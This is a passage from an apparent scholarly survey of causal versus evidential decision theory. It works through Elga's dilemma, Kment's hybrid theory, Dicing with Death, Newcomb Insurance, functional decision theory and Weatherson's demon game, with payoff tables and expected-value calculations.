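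Both proposals also bring back the problem of Betting on the Past, because they make P independent of your choice. They create a new problem for Alice if a physicist tells her that L, if true, determines that she won't affirm it. Ordinary CDT still recommends affirming L, although she can do so only if L is false. Williamson and Sandgren therefore combine their proposals with selective CDT, which leaves out outcomes she knows the laws forbid and recommends denying L in this case. Kment objects that this gives closely related problems unrelated solutions.

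Gallow keeps the past and the laws without using impossible worlds. On this view, if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same and there would have been no miracle. Gallow gives up the usual rule that if Q would have been true and R would have been true, then anything Q and R jointly entail would also have been true. Without this rule, we can't infer from the initial conditions and the laws that you would have made the same choice.

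Gallow's reason is that a causal counterfactual holds fixed whatever its antecedent doesn't influence, and your choice influences neither the laws nor the initial conditions. We can represent your choice and the laws in one causal model, and your choice and the initial conditions in another. But no correct model contains all three, because in a deterministic world the laws and the initial conditions together determine your choice. Gallow's theory therefore doesn't settle whether the laws and the initial conditions would both have been the same if you had chosen differently.

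So it gives no verdict on a bet on both together. Gallow thinks that is acceptable because, even if each part is outside your control, it is unclear whether the conjunction is. For example, you can't control whether a coin you could flip lands heads or whether it lands tails, but you can make sure that it does neither by not flipping it.

EDT also has trouble with bets of this kind. Schwarz imagines having strong evidence for L and for the claim that L and the early state of the universe entail that you will lower your arm. You affirm the conjunction of these claims by lowering your arm and deny it by raising your arm. If you raise your arm, the conjunction must be false, so your denial must be true. EDT therefore recommends denying something that you have excellent evidence for. Gallow's silence is a gap in the theory, but it isn't much of an argument for EDT.

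### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that replacing Lewis's counterfactuals with another ordinary kind doesn't solve the problem. The result covers every theory that evaluates an act by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by your credence in each on the supposition that you perform the act. EDT and the main versions of CDT work this way and differ only in the kind of supposition they use.

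Suppose that raising your hand affirms L and keeping it down denies L. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with L, entails that you raise your hand. Now consider a second problem, with the same acts and the same credences but different payoffs:

| | H is true | H is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise your hand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Keep it down | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

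These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. H concerns the year 1900, so you can't influence it. Keeping your hand down therefore causally dominates raising it, and corresponds to two-boxing. Elga proves that no theory of the kind described can recommend both affirming L in the first problem and two-boxing in the second, whatever the sizes of the two prizes. The proof uses three observations.

1. On the supposition that you raise your hand, L can be true only if H is. So H is at least as likely as L.
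2. On the supposition that you keep it down, H can be true only if L is false. So H is at most as likely as the falsity of L.
3. If H were any more likely on the supposition that you raise your hand than on the supposition that you keep it down, a large enough prize for H would make raising it better. A theory that always two-boxes therefore can't make H more likely on the supposition that you raise your hand.

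Together, these imply that L is no more likely to be true, supposing you affirm it, than to be false, supposing you deny it. Those two credences are the values of affirming and denying L. So a theory that always two-boxes in the second problem can't prefer affirming L in the first.

Elga finds each of the conflicting assumptions attractive and doesn't choose between them. Someone could say that Alice has some influence over the laws, which is a little more plausible if laws are only summaries of what happens. Dorr's view and selective CDT avoid the dilemma by giving up two-boxing when the payoffs depend on H. Using impossible worlds avoids it by giving up ordinary suppositions. Gallow's view also gives these up, because credences that hold the past and the laws fixed while varying the choice don't obey the rules of probability.

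Another option is to hold the laws fixed in one problem and the past in the other. Elga points out that this needs a rule for deciding which to hold fixed, and it isn't clear what the rule would be when a single choice combines the two bets. Schwarz is tempted by the view that there is no fact about what you should do in such cases.

The dilemma doesn't directly undermine two-boxing against an ordinary, fallible predictor. In Elga's second problem, H can fail to match your act only if L is false. A causalist can take one box in that problem and two in Nozick's original case. But causal dominance holds in both, so this causalist needs a reason other than dominance for two-boxing in the original case.

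### Fusco's defence

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco tries to keep both verdicts by treating the laws as a predictor. You are sure that some laws predict your act correctly, and nearly sure that those laws are L. So what you expect to do affects what you think the laws predicted, and CDT's advice can depend on that.

In one of Fusco's examples, you choose between staying in Hoboken and taking a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that you would go. If your credence that you will go is s, then under CDT going is worth 15s and staying is worth 10(1 − s). Going therefore looks better as you become more confident that you will go, and it beats staying only if s is above 0.4. Fusco allows you to choose any act that looks best once you are sure you will perform it.

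Elga's proof uses the same credences in both problems. Fusco replies that the prizes can change what you expect to do, so you might start with the same credences and finish with different ones. When you are offered the bet on L, you become confident that you will raise your hand and that the laws predicted it, whereas in the Newcomb problem you become confident that you will keep it down.

If you face both offers at once, Fusco adds the payoffs. Suppose keeping your hand down earns $1,000 and the bet on L pays $2,000. Then keeping your hand down no longer dominates, and you can raise it and expect to come out $1,000 ahead. If the bet on L pays only $100, keeping your hand down still dominates, so you should keep it down.

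This is a reasonable account of how deliberation can change your credences, but it doesn't seem to escape Elga's proof. By Elga's result, the credences you end up with when you decide to affirm L favour one-boxing in the second problem for some sizes of prize. Yet Fusco holds that two-boxing is better there whatever you expect to do. The Hoboken example doesn't have this difficulty. Someone who is 75% confident of staying can prefer to stay in that problem and, with the same credences, two-box in a Newcomb problem about the same journey.

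### Kment's hybrid theory

Kment accepts that two-boxing is sometimes wrong. On this theory, you hold fixed everything that your decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws, and you evaluate each act on the assumption that those facts allow it. If you are certain that they settle what you do, assuming that they allow an act amounts to assuming that you perform it. You should then follow EDT. If you are certain that they leave every option open, the assumption adds nothing, and you should follow CDT. In between, the value of an act A is

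w × (A's value under EDT if outside facts settle your act) + (1 − w) × (A's value under CDT if they do not),

where w is your credence that outside facts settle your act, given that they allow A.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and you think there is a 50% chance that the million is in the box.

| | One box | Two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain that outside facts settle your act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
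| Certain that they do not | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Whether one-boxing is right depends on whether facts beyond your influence settle your choice, and the predictor doesn't have to be infallible. The theory is also less of a compromise than it looks, because EDT's preference for one box is much larger than CDT's preference for two. If these figures apply in both conditions, one-boxing wins once w is above 1/980, or about 0.1%, so the theory recommends two-boxing only to people who are almost certain that nothing beyond their influence settles their choice.

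Kment's theory recommends affirming L in the ordinary version of Alice's case, where L's truth is independent of which acts the outside facts allow. But Kment also describes a version where it recommends denying L:

| Hypothesis | Credence | Acts it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L is true, and L and the past make you deny L | 0.6 | Deny |
| L is true, and L and the past make you affirm L | 0.1 | Affirm |
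| L is false, and the laws give you a 1/7 chance of affirming L | 0.3 | Either |

Given that affirming L is possible, L has a probability of 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. Given that denying it is possible, L is false with a probability of 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. So you should deny L, although you are 70% confident that it is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it looks like a serious drawback. In this example, people who affirm L are right 70% of the time and people who deny it are right 30%. This is the sort of record that made CDT's advice to Alice look bad.

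The theory's advice also changes abruptly, which Kment discusses as an objection. Suppose you are certain that outside facts give one of your two options a 99% chance, without settling which you choose. Two-boxing is $1,000 ahead, and it stays $1,000 ahead as you become certain that the chance is 99.9%, then 99.99%, and so on. But if you become certain that the facts settle your choice completely, one-boxing is $979,000 ahead. Teddy Seidenfeld and Ahmed have criticized discontinuities of this kind.

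Kment replies that the jump follows from a jump in the relevant credences. As long as both acts are possible, assuming that one of them is possible gives you no information about the money, so your credence in the million stays at 0.5. Once you are certain that outside facts settle your choice, your credence in the million is 0.99 on the assumption that one-boxing is possible and 0.01 on the assumption that two-boxing is.

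This explains the jump, which does not arise if you gradually become more confident that outside facts settle your choice, because w then rises gradually and the values change smoothly. But the explanation relies on evaluating each act on the assumption that it is possible, and the objection is a reason to doubt that rule. It is hard to believe that a one-in-a-million chance of choosing differently, which you will almost certainly not take, could make it rational to give up the nearly certain million.

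## Dicing with Death and Newcomb Insurance

Joyce replies to Betting on the Past that the agent has no real choice. This reply works only where the payoffs depend on a state that determines what the agent does. It doesn't apply to Ahmed's other two cases, Dicing with Death and Newcomb Insurance, which rely on a good predictor instead of determinism.

Dicing with Death extends a story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. You meet Death in Damascus, and he tells you he has an appointment with you tomorrow. He has already written the place in his book, either Damascus or Aleppo, and can't change it. You will live if you are in the other city tomorrow, but Death is an excellent predictor and wrote down the city where he expected you to be. Ahmed adds a merchant who offers, for a small fee f, to toss a coin that will decide where you go. Death can predict whether you will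 buy the toss, but not how the coin will land.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1 | 0 |
| Pay for the coin | 1/2 − f on average | 1/2 − f on average |

Here survival is worth 1 and death 0. If d is your credence that Death is in Damascus, then

U(Aleppo) = d

U(Damascus) = 1 − d

U(coin) = 1/2 − f

Either d or 1 − d is at least 1/2, so at least one of the cities scores higher than the coin wherever you believe Death is. CDT therefore never recommends paying for the coin. EDT does, because Death will almost certainly be in whichever city you pick yourself, so each city has a V of about 0, while the coin has a V of 1/2 − f.

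Causalists can't defend this refusal with the dominance argument. Tossing the coin does better than going to Aleppo if Death is in Aleppo, and better than going to Damascus if Death is in Damascus, so neither alternative causally dominates it.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a version of the case with money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, of which the buyer may buy at most one, and has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. The buyer must think at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain the $3, so CDT gives buying that box an expected gain of at least $0.50. But if the seller is right 75% of the time, buyers lose $0.25 on average. A causalist who expects this loss will pay $0.20 the day before to avoid being offered the boxes, and so lose money for certain, when they could have kept the $0.20 and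 then declined to buy a box.

### Deliberating until your credences settle

Death in Damascus was already a puzzle for CDT before Ahmed added the coin. As you lean towards Aleppo, you become more confident that Death is there, so Damascus looks better. If you then lean towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better. This is decision instability, in which leaning towards any option gives you reason to prefer another.

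The most influential causalist treatment of instability is Joyce's *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2011). Its main principle is that you should act on your expected utilities only once your credences reflect all the freely available evidence about what your acts would cause. A blackjack player who hasn't looked at her second card can work out her odds if she draws another, but it would be silly to act on them before looking. Your own inclinations can be evidence of this kind. So you calculate U for each act, become somewhat more confident that you will perform the acts that score above average, adjust your other credences to match, and repeat until nothing changes.

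Joyce applies the method to a case of Andy Egan's. You can shoot a despot, but 20% of people have a brain lesion that makes them likely to shoot and certain to miss if they do. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. At first, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and CDT seems to recommend it. But noticing this makes you more confident that you will shoot, and so more confident that you have the lesion. Your credences settle when you think the lesion is 25% likely, and both acts are then worth 0. Joyce concludes that you may rationally do either, even though you will regret whichever you choose.

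This is a good answer to Egan, who took CDT to require shooting, but it doesn't rescue CDT from Ahmed's case. When deliberation ends, all the acts you still think you might perform must tie for the highest U. The coin can't be one of them, because one of the cities has a higher U whatever your credences. As Lu shows in *On Dicing with Death* (2018), deliberation can settle only where you are equally likely to go to either city and certain not to buy the coin. Soares and Levinstein make the same point in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), with a life worth $1,000 and a coin that costs $1. The coin's U is 499, and at least one city's U is 500 or more, whether or not your credences have settled.

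Joyce also warns against trusting intuitions about which acts are rational, since psychologists have found that people make persistent mistakes, such as sticking with the status quo when a choice looks risky. This bias could explain why people are reluctant to shoot the despot, but not why they want the coin, because the status quo is to stay in Damascus and pay nothing.

Some philosophers have hoped that a similar process of deliberation would lead evidentialists to CDT's verdicts. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) examines a model by Huttegger in which a deliberating evidentialist ends up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Khan finds that the model doesn't bring the evidentialist into agreement with CDT in a version of Death in Damascus where fleeing carries a penalty, unless one adds questionable assumptions.

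### What Death can predict

When Joyce's process leaves you evenly torn between the cities, something has to break the tie. Harper wrote in 1986 that such an agent has reasoned herself into becoming a chance device. If Death can't predict how the tie will break, you have a free coin in your head, and CDT is right not to pay for another. Schwarz's 2017 post, also called *Dicing with death*, works through the possibilities. On the present scale, the average payoffs are:

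| Death can predict | Causalist | Evidentialist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 1/2 | 1/2 − f |
| Only the coin | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 1/2 − f |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Schwarz counts the first two rows as wins for CDT. But both depend on the assumption that an evidentialist can't use the coin in her head. If she could, EDT would value using it at 1/2, and she would use it too.

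Ahmed's case is the third row, and Schwarz doubts that CDT really recommends indecision there. On Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, you compare each option with your present state of indecision. If Death has foreseen how the tie will break, remaining undecided is worth 0, while each city is still worth 1/2, so you can't settle on indecision. You can't settle on buying the coin either, because once you expect to buy it, you think Death is equally likely to be in either city, and going straight to Aleppo saves the fee. Schwarz suggests that CDT may give no advice here, or may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable states. Buying the coin is the best of those states on Schwarz's measure, so a causalist with such a rule could pay after all. But indecision is worth 0 only because Death's forecast is correlated with your tie-break, and CDT normally ignores such correlations.

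Schwarz also tries to weaken the intuition by supposing that you must give up both your arms for the coin. If you are confident that you will make this trade, you can get the same even chance of living by going straight to Aleppo, and keep your arms. However, nearly everyone who acts on this reasoning will find Death in Aleppo. It also isn't obvious that giving up two arms for an even chance of living is a bad trade.

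Lu doubts that anyone could coherently believe in Death's powers. Death might predict you from your past behaviour, but you have never faced a choice like this one. He might instead simulate your thinking, but Lu argues that even a perfect simulation would only reach the point where you are evenly torn, because what you do next is random from your own perspective.

This argument assumes that whatever is random to you is random to Death. Soares and Levinstein suppose instead that you decide with a mental coin whose result Death can foresee but you can't. He could do this by simulating your whole brain, including the coin. If Death is right with probability r about people who choose a city themselves, each city has a V of 1 − r, and EDT favours the coin whenever r is greater than 1/2 + f, which is only slightly better than chance when the fee f is tiny.

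Lu's other argument compares two penalty kicks. In the first, a goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by watching your muscles and face as you run up. You have a gadget that will randomize the direction of your kick at the last moment, but it leaves a small scar. You should clearly use it. In the second, the goalkeeper makes his prediction when you step onto the pitch, then closes his eyes, and still saves 99%. Lu thinks the gadget would only give you a scar in this case, and that people favour Ahmed's coin because they confuse the second kind of case with the first.

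The intuition against using the gadget may come from doubting that the goalkeeper could save 99% of ordinary kicks with his eyes closed. If you are sure that he does, and that he saves only half of the randomized ones, it is no longer obvious that you should leave the gadget alone. Lu admits that CDT's advice in Dicing with Death is highly counterintuitive, and that causalists will do badly if the case is possible and they can't randomize in their heads.

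### Rejecting CDT without accepting EDT

Soares and Levinstein think that you should buy the coin and that CDT is therefore wrong, but they also reject EDT. In their example, you have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends you a letter saying that she sent it because either you have no termites and will pay her $1,000, or you have termites and won't pay. EDT recommends paying, since paying would be excellent evidence that you have no termites. But paying doesn't get rid of termites, so CDT recommends refusing.

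People who would pay when they get the letter are worse off overall than people who would refuse. Termites are just as common in both groups, but those who would pay lose an extra $1,000 whenever they have no termites. An evidentialist can point out that, among people who get the letter, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000, but that comparison is misleading because the policy only affects who receives a letter.

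Soares and Levinstein propose functional decision theory, on which you ask what would happen if your decision procedure produced a different result everywhere it runs. Death predicts you by running something close to a copy of your procedure. If your procedure produced "Aleppo", he would be in Aleppo, so you should buy the coin. Whether you have termites doesn't depend on your procedure, so you should refuse to pay the letter-writer. The theory also recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Its main weakness is that it needs an account of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output, and Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that no full account exists.

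They also offer a case that doesn't depend on how causalists treat indecision. Besides the two cities, you can climb Mount Olympus, which is worth $500 if Death meets you there and −$1 if he doesn't. Either city is worth $0 if Death is there and $1,000 otherwise. Both cities causally dominate the mountain, so no ordinary version of CDT can recommend it, but people who climb it get $500 and people who choose a city get nothing. However, a committed two-boxer can treat this case as another Newcomb problem, which is harder to do with the coin case.

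### Newcomb Insurance

Newcomb Insurance has two stages. In the first, the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The other box is empty. In the second, before you open anything, you must bet on the prediction. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The table gives the total payoff of each plan and its value under EDT if the predictor is 80% reliable.

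| Plan | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes | V at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box, bet right | $125 | −$75 | 85 |
| One box, bet wrong | $75 | $75 | 75 |
| Two boxes, bet right | $25 | $25 | 25 |
| Two boxes, bet wrong | $175 | −$25 | 15 |

For example, the first plan is worth 0.8 × 125 − 0.2 × 75 = 85. EDT recommends it.

Whatever the prediction was, "two boxes, bet wrong" pays $50 more than "one box, bet right", and "one box, bet wrong" pays $50 more than "two boxes, bet right". So each plan that ends in betting right is dominated by one that ends in betting wrong. Yet a causalist who trusts the predictor will bet right, because by the second stage they know which boxes they took and are 80% confident that the predictor foresaw that choice. Betting right is then worth 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 75 = $5, and betting wrong is worth −$5. CDT and EDT agree on these values.

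Ahmed uses Newcomb Insurance only to answer a complaint two-boxers often make, that one-boxers could have done better. According to Weirich's review, Ahmed takes this complaint to rely on the principle that an option is irrational if you know that it leaves you worse off, in your actual situation, than some identifiable alternative would have. In Newcomb Insurance, causalists and evidentialists can both know that a different pair of choices would have paid them $50 more. Ahmed concludes that the complaint counts against both theories and so can't be a reason to prefer CDT.

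Weirich replies that a causalist can accept the principle for single choices and reject it for sequences. When you choose the boxes, you don't directly control how you will bet later, so we should assess the rationality of each choice when you make it. This distinction is reasonable and preserves the complaint against one-boxing, but it makes CDT's advice depend on whether you choose a whole plan at once or in steps. If you had to commit to a plan at the start, CDT would rule out both plans that end in betting right, but if you choose in two steps, it leads you to one of them. EDT recommends "one box, bet right" either way.

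Radford Neal, a statistician, gave a different reply in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (August 2026). CDT rules out two of the four plans, but someone following it can't settle on either of the others. If you lean towards "two boxes, bet wrong", you think the predictor probably foresaw two boxes, which makes that plan worth only $15. "One box, bet wrong" is worth a guaranteed $75, so you switch. But then you think she probably foresaw one box, which makes "two boxes, bet wrong" worth $135, so you switch back.

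Neal argues that this makes the case impossible to realise by ordinary means. Suppose a display shows "1" or "2", a button switches between them, and a hidden timer makes the current number final. You will keep pressing the button, and the result will depend on details such as whether you are thinking about dinner or fidgeting in an uncomfortable chair. A predictor who works from statistics about people like you cannot foresee it. You keep switching because you think the two predictions are about equally likely. If your choice is also independent of the prediction, the predictor has only a 50% chance of being right, but betting on her makes sense only if she is right more than 75% of the time.

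That leaves a predictor who simulates your thoughts in detail. On Neal's view, the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell that it wasn't you. So you might be the simulation, in which case your choice causes the prediction. CDT then agrees with EDT. If you expect your counterpart to choose as you do, "one box, bet right" is worth about $125, and it is the only plan that still looks best once you expect to choose it.

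Neal's argument about instability is convincing for people who choose among whole plans, but less so for a causalist who foresees that they will bet on the predictor being right. They first choose between taking one box and taking two, with that bet to follow in either case. One-boxing is better if they think the predictor probably expected it. Leaning towards either option makes them more confident that she foresaw it, so the decision is stable, as Neal acknowledges. Such a person could be fairly predictable, as Ahmed's argument requires. Neal fairly objects that first impressions shouldn't decide the matter, but this doesn't prove that nobody could predict the choice. The simulated version also changes the case, because someone who may be causing the prediction can no longer treat it as fixed.

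### A game in which EDT does worse

Evidentialists still have the argument that their theory makes people richer in Newcomb's problem. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which it predictably makes them poorer. You see the result of a fair coin toss and then announce "Up" or "Down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin hears you and guesses how it landed. The demon has already predicted what you would say in each case, almost perfectly. If your announcement is uninformative or a surprise, the demon guesses at random. Your payoffs are:

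| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, everyone should say Up. Suppose it lands tails. If the demon expected you to say Up on tails, Up is worth 34 on average and Down 22. If the demon expected Down, Up is worth 40 and Down 44. An evidentialist trusts the prediction, compares 34 with 44, and says Down. But the demon can then always tell how the coin landed, so evidentialists get 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

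Gallow has proposed a causal theory that compares the sum of the two values for Up, 74, with the sum for Down, 66, and recommends Up. People who follow it say Up every time, so the demon learns nothing from their answer and has to guess. They average 127, mostly because of the 400.

Not every version of CDT does so well. Frank Arntzenius's version gives the same advice as EDT here, and the advice of Joyce's version depends on what you initially expect to do. Weatherson is trying to show only that evidentialists can't consistently appeal to who ends up richer, not to refute EDT. If the payoff of 400 were instead less than 60, evidentialists would end up richer than Gallow's followers, although neither theory's advice would change and that payoff is irrelevant once the coin has landed tails.

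Wells proposed an earlier sequential case, and Ahmed objected that evidentialists and causalists start it with different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson's game avoids this objection because everyone says Up on heads and everyone who sees tails knows the same things. An evidentialist could insist on comparing only people who have seen tails, among whom those who say Down get 44 and those who say Up get 34. But those figures are EDT's own expected values, so they can't give a causalist an independent reason to accept EDT.
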